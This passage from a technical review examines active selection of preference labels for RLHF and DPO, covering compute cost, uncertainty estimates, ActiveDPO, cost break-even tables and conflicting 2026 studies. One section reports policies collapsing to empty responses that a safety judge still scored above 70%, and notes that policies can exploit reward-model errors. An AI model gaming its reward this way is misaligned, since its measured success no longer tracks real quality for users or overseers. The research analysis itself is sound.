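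The repair would also require the earlier step of the proof, which converts 3-SAT into the puzzle, to run in quasi-polynomial time. Foster and colleagues state that step only as a contradiction with the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, so someone would have to check its running time.

The new algorithms are far too slow to refute this weaker assumption. With a million variables, and ignoring constants, the exponent in OpenAI's running time is about 970,000, while log³ n is about 8,000. Fortnow notes that the result is not close to fast enough to give subexponential algorithms for all of NP, and quasi-polynomial algorithms would be at least that fast.

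Even if the theorem were restored, it would apply only to worst cases, in which β shrinks as the number of features grows. It would not show that XPO fails at the β a developer uses in practice.

The hidden-response lower bound still holds, because it concerns the number of samples and does not depend on which puzzles are hard. SpannerSampling's guarantee does not depend on the hypothesis either. A better training loss might therefore still match SpannerSampling's label count without its filtering, but learners that see only samples and features would still need more samples when coverage is poor.

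## What does active selection cost to run on a language model?

The guarantee for SpannerSampling allows for quadrillions of samples, but the methods that researchers run on language models typically choose among 3 to 20 responses per prompt. Choosing still takes computation that random selection avoids:

- **Generating candidates.** Random selection needs only two responses for each label.
- **Scoring pairs.** Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. A reward model that scores responses separately needs 16 passes through the network and then 120 subtractions, but a judge that reads both responses together needs 120 passes.
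- **Estimating uncertainty.** The learner needs a standard error or a set of plausible reward models.
- **Updating the information matrix** after each choice.
- **Refitting the model** between rounds.
- **Waiting.** Labelers may sit idle while the learner does all this.

How many extra responses active selection requires depends on how many the passive method already generates. The passive online method of Asghari and colleagues generates 16 responses to each prompt because it also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, so choosing which pair to label requires no extra responses. Online DPO generates only two per prompt, while the active method AERO generates 20. Over three runs, Singhal and colleagues count 3.84 million responses for AERO and 384,000 for online DPO.

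### Small features and cheap updates

The information matrix H has one row and one column for each feature. If every weight of an eight-billion-parameter model counted as a feature, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods therefore often use only the inputs to the network's last layer as features. For Llama-3-8B this gives 4,096 features and a matrix of 16.8 million entries, which takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry.

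The selection score zᵀH⁻¹z needs the inverse of H. Computing it from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations, or about 69 billion here. But each label adds only a single term, w zzᵀ with w = p(1−p), and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly:

(H + w zzᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − w uuᵀ/(1 + w zᵀu), where u = H⁻¹z.

This takes on the order of d² operations, about 17 million. The same formula updates the scores. For another pair with feature difference v, the squared standard error falls by w(vᵀu)²/(1 + w zᵀu), which takes about d multiplications once the learner has u. Updating the scores of 50,000 pairs then takes about 200 million multiplications instead of 840 billion.

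The shortcut is exact only while the earlier terms stay the same. Refitting the reward weights changes every p, and retraining the network changes every z. The learner must then rebuild H from all its labeled pairs or work with an outdated matrix.

A learner that plans its whole dataset in advance can use Frank–Wolfe methods to find the best share of labels for each pair. It starts from equal shares and scores each pair by zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is now the average of zzᵀ under the current shares. It then finds the pair with the highest score, g, moves a fraction (g/d − 1)/(g − 1) of all the labels to that pair, and repeats. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the shares are optimal once no score exceeds d, so the learner can stop at that point.

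In the example with four pairs, d is 2, and the accuracy pair has the highest score, 3.7, when all shares are equal. One step raises its share from 25% to 49%, close to the optimal 50%. Each step rescales H and adds one term, so the low-compute update works here too.

### Fitting without starting again

Suppose a learner collects 200,000 labels in batches of 64 and refits its reward model on all the labels so far after every batch. Even if each refit reads every label only once, the learner reads 313 million labels in total, about 1,560 times as many as in a single pass over the final dataset. Refitting every 25,600 labels, as in the periodic method of Asghari and colleagues, reduces the total to 4.6 times a single pass, but the learner then chooses queries using older estimates.

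Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, remove the refitting. Their learner keeps only its current weights θ and a matrix H that summarises the earlier labels. When a new label arrives, it takes one step,

θ − ηH⁻¹g, where g = (σ(zᵀθ) − y)z,

and moves the result back into the permitted range of weights if necessary. Here y is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and H already includes a term for the new pair. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the step small in directions that earlier labels cover well and larger in unfamiliar ones, so the learner does not need to reread old labels to avoid undoing what it learned from them.

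Total computation over T labels then grows in proportion to T, compared with T² log T for full refitting after each label, and storage stays constant. The bound on lost reward is of the same order as the one Li and colleagues quote for the refitting method of Das and colleagues. The final version of the paper, *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, presents the growing computation needed for repeated refitting as the main bottleneck of online RLHF.

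Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 6,400 labels from UltraFeedback. They avoided storing the d × d matrix by using conjugate gradients, which finds H⁻¹z by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. The table gives averages over five runs on four A800 GPUs.

| Fitting | Selection | Reward-model accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refit | Random | 69.5% | 4,876 |
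| Full refit | Active | 69.8% | 4,982 |
| One pass | Random | 69.0% | 1,456 |
| One pass | Active | 70.4% | 1,489 |

One-pass fitting cut the time by 70%, while active selection added only about 2%. That 2% leaves out much of the work selection would require elsewhere, because the dataset already contained the responses and the learner didn't have to generate any. In the one-pass runs, selection added 33 seconds over 800 batches, or 0.04 seconds per batch. An eight-billion-parameter model cannot read tens of thousands of pairs in that time, so the learner probably had the features already or scored only a small part of the pool. The experiment is good evidence that the matrix calculations take little time, but it provides little evidence about the time needed to generate and read candidates.

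### Many heads on one backbone

Unlike the matrix formulas, an ensemble does not require a linear reward. A hundred separate copies of a nine-billion-parameter model would have 900 billion parameters, so ensemble members usually share one large network, called the backbone, and differ only in a small network on top of it, called a head.

Asghari and colleagues use a version called an epistemic neural network. It takes an extra input, a number from 0 to 100, that selects which reward estimate to return. Zero selects the main estimate. Each other number selects the sum of two small networks:

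- a prior network, which starts with random weights and never changes, and
- a differential network, which trains on the labels.

On familiar responses, each differential network learns to correct the random output of its prior network, so the hundred sums agree. On unfamiliar responses, it has not learned this correction, so the random priors make the sums differ. The additional networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

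For each prompt, the backbone processes each of 16 responses once. The heads then produce 100 reward estimates per response, or 1,600 in total. From these, the learner computes the 12,000 win probabilities that the infomax rule needs, 100 for each of the 120 pairs of responses. These last steps take little compute compared with running the backbone. Training the differential networks also takes little compute, because the backbone stays frozen while they update. Only training the main estimate changes the backbone.

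Singhal and colleagues use a penalty that keeps each of AERO's 20 heads close to its own random starting weights, instead of using prior networks.

In both designs, the heads can still share mistakes that come from the backbone. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

### ActiveDPO

Last-layer features describe a frozen network, but DPO changes the policy throughout training. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes features from the policy itself. It uses the gradient of the reward that DPO implies for a response, which measures how much a small change in each weight would alter that reward. For a linear reward θᵀφ, the gradient is φ, so this extends the linear method to networks.

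The score of a pair is again √(zᵀV⁻¹z). Here z is the difference between the gradients of the two responses, and V is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. In the experiments, each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws 1,000 prompts, and the current policy writes three responses to each, which gives 3,000 pairs.
2. The learner computes a gradient for every response, compresses it to 8,192 numbers and scales it to length 1.
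3. It picks the highest-scoring pair, adds that pair's term to V, recomputes the scores and repeats until it has 50 pairs.
4. It obtains the labels and trains the policy on them with DPO for four passes.

Lin and colleagues compress the gradients in two stages, first restricting them to LoRA weights, a small set of added matrices that developers often train in place of the full network. LoRA weights amount to 1–2% of the model, or 70 to 140 million numbers for a seven-billion-parameter policy. Storing these gradients for 3,000 responses would take about 0.8 to 1.7 terabytes.

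The second stage multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, a projection that roughly preserves inner products by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. With 8,192 dimensions, the typical error in the inner product of two unit vectors is between 0.011 and 0.016. The 3,000 projected gradients fit into about 98 megabytes. In tests with other sizes, policies were worse with fewer dimensions and did not improve with more.

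Scaling the gradients to norm 1 is meant to stop the score from favouring responses of a particular length. Lin and colleagues contradict themselves on the direction of this bias, saying in one place that longer texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones. In their experiments, the scaling improved results on long-form question answering but made little difference on summaries, which vary less in length.

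A learner that selects 50 pairs at once recomputes gradients and retrains once per 50 labels instead of after every label. It can update V after each choice without waiting for labels, because V depends only on the gradients. As in D-optimal design, this update discourages near-duplicates. If a pair has a squared score of 9, choosing it once lowers the squared score of an exact duplicate to 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. A squared score of 0.1 falls only to 0.09, so the update discourages duplicates most where the learner is most uncertain. The policy and its gradients, however, stay fixed until the batch is complete.

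#### The theory behind the score

Lin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the margin predicted by a sufficiently wide, fully connected network is at most a multiple of the pair's score plus a small extra term. Up to a logarithmic factor, that term shrinks with the width m as m^(−1/6), so halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide.

The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes networks so wide that their gradients hardly change during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients. Extending the proof to transformers requires that the kernel stay constant during training, which earlier work has established, and that the trained network's predictions converge to a Gaussian process, which nobody has proved in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

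The practical method also departs from the theorem by compressing and rescaling gradients and leaving out a penalty on the weights. The theorem supports the score as a measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't bound the number of labels the method needs or prove that the method beats random selection.

#### Results

Lin and colleagues compare ActiveDPO with random selection, Active Preference Optimization and Muldrew and colleagues' method. They test three older models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B) on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. They give each method 50 labels per round and measure the average reward of responses to 100 prompts.

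Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO gave higher rewards than the alternatives across the six combinations of model and task, though its lead on summaries with Llama-2 had nearly disappeared by the last round. Its win rate against the initial policy was generally the highest only in the last few rounds. The method of Muldrew and colleagues did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues publish these scores only as graphs and do not state how many labels ActiveDPO saves at equal quality.

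The same reward models, trained on human preferences, provided the labels and graded the results, so a policy that learned to exploit a reward model's mistakes would score well. *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the question-answering reward model as a deliberately weak judge.

A separate experiment supports using the policy's own gradients. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. The test is small, but it gives some reason to doubt that one fixed selection of comparisons suits every model.

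ActiveDPO therefore requires a lot of computation. It generates 60 responses for each label and runs a forward and backward pass through the policy on each one. After each update, it also recomputes the gradients of the pairs it has already labeled. Lin and colleagues report that these passes take most of the time, while the projection is relatively fast. They give no running times, but argue that the computation is justified because human labels usually cost far more.

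### When do the saved labels pay for the computation?

Suppose a label costs h and random selection costs c in computation per label. For active selection, take 20.2c, the ratio that *Random Is Hard to Beat* measured for one method. If active selection needs only a fraction f of the labels, it is cheaper when

f(h + 20.2c) < h + c, or h > c(20.2f − 1)/(1 − f).

| Labels saved | Active selection pays if a label costs more than |
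|---|---|
| 10% | 172c |
| One sixth | 95c |
| One third | 37c |
| Half | 18c |
| 90% | 1.1c |

This calculation treats measured wall-clock time as money, so it assumes that every second costs the same under both methods.

Estimating the cost in dollars requires a value for c. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports times of 8.95 seconds for random selection and 180.93 seconds for active selection on an H200 GPU. It labels them as seconds per query but describes them as the time for a whole cycle of selecting, labeling and updating on a batch. If each cycle covers one label, c is 8.95 seconds, or 0.75 cents at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. If it covers a batch of 64, c is 0.14 seconds, or 0.012 cents.

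The label prices below are also assumptions. An AI judge that reads 1,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens costs 0.1 cents per label. A label costs 25 cents from a person paid $15 an hour who takes one minute, and $5 from an expert paid $60 an hour who takes five minutes. The $500,000 contract that Lambert describes would also cost $5 per label if it delivered 100,000 comparisons.

| Labeler | Price per label | Saving needed, one label per cycle | Saving needed, 64 labels per cycle |
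|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.001 | 94% | 67% |
| Quick human judgement | $0.25 | 36% | 0.9% |
| Expert | $5 | 2.8% | 0.04% |

With a cheap AI judge, active selection saves money only if it eliminates at least two thirds of the labels, and a developer would usually do better to buy more labels on randomly chosen examples. With an expert, eliminating even a small share of the labels covers the cost of the computation. For quick human judgements, whether active selection saves money depends on which interpretation of the measured times is right.

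The ratio of 20.2 is specific to one method and one implementation. Singhal and colleagues estimate that three runs of AERO on a one-billion-parameter model used about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 purchased labels, compared with about 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels for online DPO. AERO generated ten times as many responses but used only 2.4 times as much GPU time. It used 93 more GPU-hours and 110,200 fewer labels, or about three extra GPU-seconds for each label saved. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is a quarter of a cent per label, which is more than the assumed price of an AI judge's label but far less than any of the human prices. AERO also had the higher win rate at equal computation once each run had used about 12 GPU-hours.

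### Paying people to wait

When people do the labeling, their idle time can cost much more than the GPU. A 181-second active cycle uses about 15 cents of GPU time at the assumed price, and an expert paid $60 an hour who waits through it costs another $3. If each expert judges one pair per cycle, a $5 label ends up costing about $8, and active selection has to save more than a third of the labels to break even. If each expert judged ten pairs per cycle and the cycle took no longer, the required saving would fall to between 5% and 8%.

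A developer can avoid most of the waiting by selecting the next batch while people label the current one. The next batch is then selected without the current batch's answers, so it may include comparisons that those answers make unnecessary.

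## Does active selection beat random choice in experiments with language models?

Results have conflicted from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They used an ensemble of reward models and selected the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In their ablations, this worked worse than random choice on some tasks.

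Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used ensembles of reward models for active selection and found no gain over random choice. Disagreement between the ensemble members was only weakly related to their errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

Several papers from 2024 reported that active selection reduced the amount of feedback needed. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that it needed far fewer queries than passive sampling to reach high performance. Double Thompson sampling did best, while infomax learned quickly at first but later fell well behind. Muldrew and colleagues reported faster learning than with randomly chosen pairs, and Melo and colleagues reported needing 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of stored human preferences. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment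 for LLMs*, the SEA method beat earlier active methods at summarising Reddit posts with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

All these experiments used models that are now old. Three larger studies from 2026 reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues put the gains in the earlier literature at two- to fivefold, and in March 2026 they reported a gain of more than tenfold on a wider range of prompts. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained to imitate good answers but had not been through RLHF. A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human judgements served as the labeler. For each pair of answers, it converted the two rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled a preference from it, so the labels were noisy. They later used the same simulator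 to measure win rates.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the active method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Periodic retraining and online training with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF. Neither closed the gap to the active method, according to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. Active selection therefore improved results beyond what online training achieved alone. It is harder to state by how much, because Asghari and colleagues plot win-rate curves for all four methods but give a label ratio only for the comparison with offline RLHF.

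Comparing the active method with passive online training is a fairly clean test of selection, because the two methods are almost identical apart from how they choose the pair. The active method's reward model also has a larger head, but a larger head did not improve the other methods. In online training, the policy learns directly from the queried pair as well as from the responses with the highest and lowest scores. Selection could therefore help by improving the reward model or by giving the policy better pairs to train on, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

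The tenfold figure reflects several changes besides selection. The online methods train the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline method trains it on random pairs. The online methods also use what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. The ordinary update raises the probability of A and lowers the probability of B, both with strength 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. A nudge of 0.05 would change these strengths to 0.25 and 0.15, which adds a slight push towards both responses. Without the nudge, the win rate of online training collapsed after a number of batches. Saving an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

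One of two example prompts is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The selection rule ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair of responses, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. Asghari and colleagues produced these examples before the reward model had seen any labels, so its 100 random heads could disagree only because the underlying network represented the two responses differently. Early in training, the rule therefore comes close to picking the two most dissimilar responses. A much simpler rule that measured dissimilarity directly might achieve part of the gain, but the experiment did not include one.

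Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results, and no independent replication appears to have followed. They developed each method by trial and error, so outsiders cannot check whether the baselines were tuned as much as the active method.

### The 1,000-fold projection

The paper's abstract also projects that the active method with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion. This figure comes from fitting the curve

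w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the formula gives a 50% win rate, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink.

The paper's text does not give the fitted values of a and b, but its two main comparisons imply the ratio between the exponents. If the active method went from 20,000 to one million labels, a 50-fold increase, the offline method would have to go from 200,000 to one billion, a 5,000-fold increase, to match it. The active method's b must then be about ln 5,000 / ln 50 ≈ 2.2 times the offline method's.

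The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the gain at one million labels would be about 340-fold for a ratio of 1.9 and about 2,400-fold for a ratio of 2.4. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected.

Another problem is that the curve assumes both methods approach a 100% win rate. On a prompt with one short correct answer, the trained model and the starting model may both give that answer, and the simulator scores the comparison at 50% however long training continues. If this happens on one prompt in ten, the average win rate cannot exceed 95%. Both curves must eventually flatten, and the projected gain could be too high or too low depending on which flattens first. Unlike the measured tenfold gain, the 1,000-fold gain is a guess about a range that no experiment has reached.

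### Random pairs in online DPO

A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* reported no consistent advantage for active selection. Its experiments used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Each run had 625 steps with 64 pairs per step and used each pair for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels per run.

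The labels came from judges of very different quality. DeBERTa, a small, old reward model, was a deliberately weak judge. The others were Skywork (a strong open reward model), Beaver (a safety reward model) and three sizes of GPT-5. Each judge was also used to measure how often the policies trained on its own labels won against the model before DPO.

With the GPT-5 judges, which were the most capable, random choice had the higher win rate in every comparison. The figures are averages over three runs.

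| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instruction following | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

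The largest difference, 19 points for Qwen3-1.7B, is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about one point. On instruction following, with the full GPT-5 as judge, the actively trained policy did not beat the model it started from.

Active selection had a higher average win rate than random choice in 10 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, and a lower one in the other 17. Its five largest leads all occurred where the random runs had standard deviations of about 20 points or more. In the other five, its lead was 3 points or less.

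#### Fewer collapses, sometimes

The large variation came from policies that stopped working as language models. In one example, the average response from Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. An empty response cannot be harmful, which may be why a safety judge preferred it. The damage showed up on seven standard benchmarks, including tests of science questions and common sense, but not in the win rate.

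On the harmlessness task, active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from such collapses. With the Beaver judge, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.06 points under active selection and fell by 9.55 points under random choice, with a standard deviation of 15.90 across the three random runs. These figures are consistent with two random runs that lost almost nothing and one that lost about 28 points. One collapse in three random runs and none in three active runs is weak evidence, because a single collapse would occur in the random group half the time by chance.

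The same pattern appeared on harmlessness for Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the protection did not extend to instruction following. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random choice. A developer worried about collapse would do better to run the benchmarks regularly than to rely on the selection rule.

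#### One selection rule

The most important limit of *Random Is Hard to Beat* is that it tested only one form of active selection, a two-stage rule based on the method of Muldrew and colleagues. The learner first keeps the prompts with the highest estimated entropy,

−(1/M) × Σ log π(y | x),

where the sum runs over the policy's M responses to the prompt. It then picks the pairs whose rewards, as implied by DPO, differ most.

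Neither stage measures epistemic uncertainty about people's preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy because the policy can write many different poems, even if the learner can already predict which kind people like. As written, the formula also sums log-probabilities over the whole response without dividing by its length, so it favours prompts that call for long answers. The second stage picks pairs like the accuracy pair from the earlier example, whose outcome the policy already predicts with high confidence. The result is good evidence against this rule in online DPO, but little evidence about infomax or D-optimal design.

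The experiments also compared the methods at one fixed budget. Where the two methods finished level, this comparison would miss any faster learning by the two-stage rule. The fixed budget does not explain the cases where the rule finished far behind, as it did with GPT-5-mini.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes the strength of random choice to two causes: pre-trained models need little steering, and a policy's own responses are already informative, so almost any pair works. The experiments varied judge and model quality but not response diversity, so the second cause remains a hypothesis. The paper leaves open whether its conclusion holds for models of 70 billion parameters or more, and for tasks such as coding and long reasoning.

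### Nine rules on one pool of responses

Melikidze and colleagues compared more selection rules than either of these studies, using their ActiveUltraFeedback system, presented at ICML 2026. Thirty open models from 12 families each wrote one response to each of about 60,000 prompts. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the responses differed greatly in quality.

An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model estimated the reward of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule picked two responses, and a large Qwen model scored both on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average score won the comparison. The ensemble was then retrained, and the process continued with the next batch of 64 prompts.

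Melikidze and colleagues used the finished datasets to train an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model in two ways. They fitted a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, and they trained a policy with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The two sets of scores show whether the same comparisons are good for both reward modeling and policy training.

Four of the nine rules ignore the ensemble:

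- Random choice picks any two responses.
- The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the others.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen pairs the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumes the larger model wins, so it needs no labels.

Infomax and double Thompson sampling work much as described earlier. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any rival, then pairs it with the rival against which that chance is lowest. The remaining two rules, DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling, are designed to pair responses that differ widely in quality.

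The table shows the average quality gap between the winning and losing responses, on the judge's scale of 1 to 5, and the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Quality gap | Policy after DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
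| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.94 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +11.1 | +31.8 |

For DPO, three established active rules (infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB) did worse than random choice. They also did worse on three other collections of up to 272,000 prompts. The two large-gap rules beat random choice on all four collections.

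The quality gap accounts for most of this pattern. Rules with a gap below 1 point improved the policy by less than 5 points, and those with a gap above 1.6 improved it by 11 to 14. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as designed, but then compared them with each other, and DPO learned little from such pairs.

Infomax failed for a different reason. The large, recent models almost always scored near the top, so the ensemble had little uncertainty about them. The small, older models varied unpredictably in quality, so infomax kept selecting their responses. Even its winning responses averaged only 3.7 points, compared with 4.5 for random choice, so the policy learned to imitate mediocre answers.

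#### Label savings

DPO produced better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 labels from either large-gap rule than with 60,000 labels from random choice, which is the basis for the claim that active selection needs as little as one sixth of the data. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 actively chosen labels, about a third fewer, to match the full dataset without active selection.

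Policies trained on random pairs ended 7 to 8 points lower than those trained on large-gap pairs, so the two kinds of data approach different levels of quality, and the sixfold figure is not a saving in the usual sense. If random pairs stop helping early, no number of them would match the large-gap pairs, and the ratio of label counts depends mainly on where it is measured.

DeltaQwen produced the best policy in the table without requesting any comparisons, which raises the question of what the labels contribute. If DPO mainly needs a clear contrast between a good and a bad answer, a developer can get it by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's. However, DeltaQwen's data produced by far the worst reward model, and its policies did much worse with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO. The large-gap rules remained among the best with all three methods.

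Results also depend on the type of benchmark. Much of the lead in DPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model judges written answers. Double reverse Thompson sampling gained 25.9 points there, versus 7.7 for random choice, and 14.3 points on TruthfulQA, versus 5.6. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, its average gain over five repeat runs was 2.5 points, about the same as the 2.8 for random choice.

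#### How solid are the gains?

The repeat runs also weaken the evidence that active selection produces better reward models than random choice. Over five runs, double reverse Thompson sampling improved the reward model by 27.7 points on average and DeltaUCB by 28.2. Both gains are well below those in the main table and almost equal to the 27.8 points for random choice.

Tuning may explain part of the difference. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each rule that used the ensemble and kept the one with the best benchmark results. Rules without an ensemble had no such settings. If 12 settings are equally good and differ only by noise, the best will score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. For reward models, that is 2 to 4 points, which could account for the whole lead of double reverse Thompson sampling over random choice. The repeat runs may also have used the settings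 tuned for DPO, which would lower their reward-model scores.

For DPO, the same calculation gives an advantage of only about 1 point. In the repeat runs, the two rules still gained 11.4 and 10.1 points, compared with 4.6 for random choice. The gain from large gaps is therefore reliable in DPO but uncertain in reward models.

### Why do the results disagree?

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

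| | Asghari and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | 16 from the current policy | Several from the current policy | One from each of 30 models |
| What the learner selects | Pairs | Prompts, then pairs | Pairs |
| Basis of selection | Disagreement among 100 heads | Policy entropy and DPO margin | Mostly an ensemble of 20 heads |
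| What the labels train | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy, through DPO | A policy through DPO, or a reward model |
| Main comparison | Offline RLHF | Random pairs in online DPO | Random pairs from the same pool |
| Main measure | Win rate | Win rate and benchmarks | Benchmarks |

#### The baseline

The tenfold figure uses offline training as its baseline, so it should be larger than any gain measured against random pairs from the current policy. But the active method of Asghari and colleagues also beat passive online training, while the active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* did not beat its own online baseline. The difference in baselines explains much of the difference in size between the results, but not why only one study found a gain over online random choice.

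#### Measuring uncertainty

A more promising explanation is that the ensemble, unlike the two-stage rule, measured uncertainty about people's preferences. Nobody has run both rules in the same training setup, so this explanation is untested.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the measure matters. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that both the uncertainty estimate and the way the learner used it were critical to their savings. In the control experiment for AERO, which also trained with online DPO, choosing prompts by ensemble disagreement did better than choosing them at random, though the comparison covered only three pairs of runs.

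Using an ensemble does not guarantee that active selection will beat random choice. ActiveUltraFeedback tested five active rules with the same kind of ensemble. In DPO, three did worse than random choice and two did much better. Even with good uncertainty estimates, a learner can choose comparisons that are of little use for training.

#### Training through a reward model

A reward model can apply what it learns from one comparison to any number of new responses, but ordinary DPO trains the policy only on the labeled pairs. An informative pair of mediocre responses can therefore improve a reward model and still be a poor training example for a policy.

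ActiveUltraFeedback provides the best test of this idea, because it used each rule to build datasets for both DPO and reward models. Infomax was 3 points worse than random choice for DPO and 2 points better for reward models. The 2-point lead is just below the level that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, and on the largest collection of prompts, infomax was 5 points worse than random choice for reward models. The test supports the view that infomax pairs are bad for DPO, but it does not confirm that they reliably produce better reward models.

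Asghari and colleagues found that online training without a reward model was uncompetitive, though still somewhat better than offline RLHF. This shows that a reward model helps online training. Determining whether selection helps more when there is a reward model would require testing active and random pairs both with and without one.

Active selection may still help when the policy is trained with DPO. SEA and AERO both reported savings with DPO, but they used a separate ensemble to choose the pairs. The setup that failed in *Random Is Hard to Beat* used only the policy being trained to choose them.

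#### The candidate pool

The number of candidate responses limits what a learner can choose, and their variety also matters. When one policy writes all 16 responses, many are likely to be paraphrases, and a random pair may contain almost no information. Random pairs already differ a good deal when 30 different models write the responses, but a rule that selects for uncertainty can increasingly pick responses from the worst models. Infomax may have been more useful to Asghari and colleagues because their pool contained no weak models.

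Melikidze and colleagues tested part of this explanation by running double reverse Thompson sampling on smaller pools. Results were much worse with only the 15 largest models, and reasonably good with only the 15 smallest. A pool of the five largest and five smallest models did about as well as all 30, so variety mattered more than pool size, at least for a rule that needs a large gap between the two responses. They did not test infomax on these pools or on responses from a single policy.

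#### What counts as success

The same dataset can rank high or low depending on how it is tested. DeltaQwen's comparisons ranked first for DPO and last for reward models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, some policies had high win rates but lost most of their ability to answer questions. Asghari and colleagues reported only win rates, measured by the same simulator that provided the labels, so it is unclear whether performance on other tasks fell.

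Double Thompson sampling was the best method for Dwaracherla and colleagues, who kept the policy fixed and improved only the reward model, but it did worse than random choice on both measures in ActiveUltraFeedback. A plausible explanation is that the experiments tested different abilities. The method concentrates on the best candidates, which helps when a reward model has to pick the winner from a set of good responses. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of judgements, including safety and factual errors, for which a learner also needs to see bad responses. However, the two experiments also used different models, prompts and candidate pools, and nobody has tested these differences separately.

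Selecting near-ties has also helped learners that must order close alternatives correctly. Zhao and Jun report that it improved the accuracy of reward models and the responses those models picked from several candidates. A selection rule that has worked for one kind of learner may do worse than random choice for another, so a developer has to decide what the labels will train before choosing a rule.

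## Do the savings hold with real human labelers?

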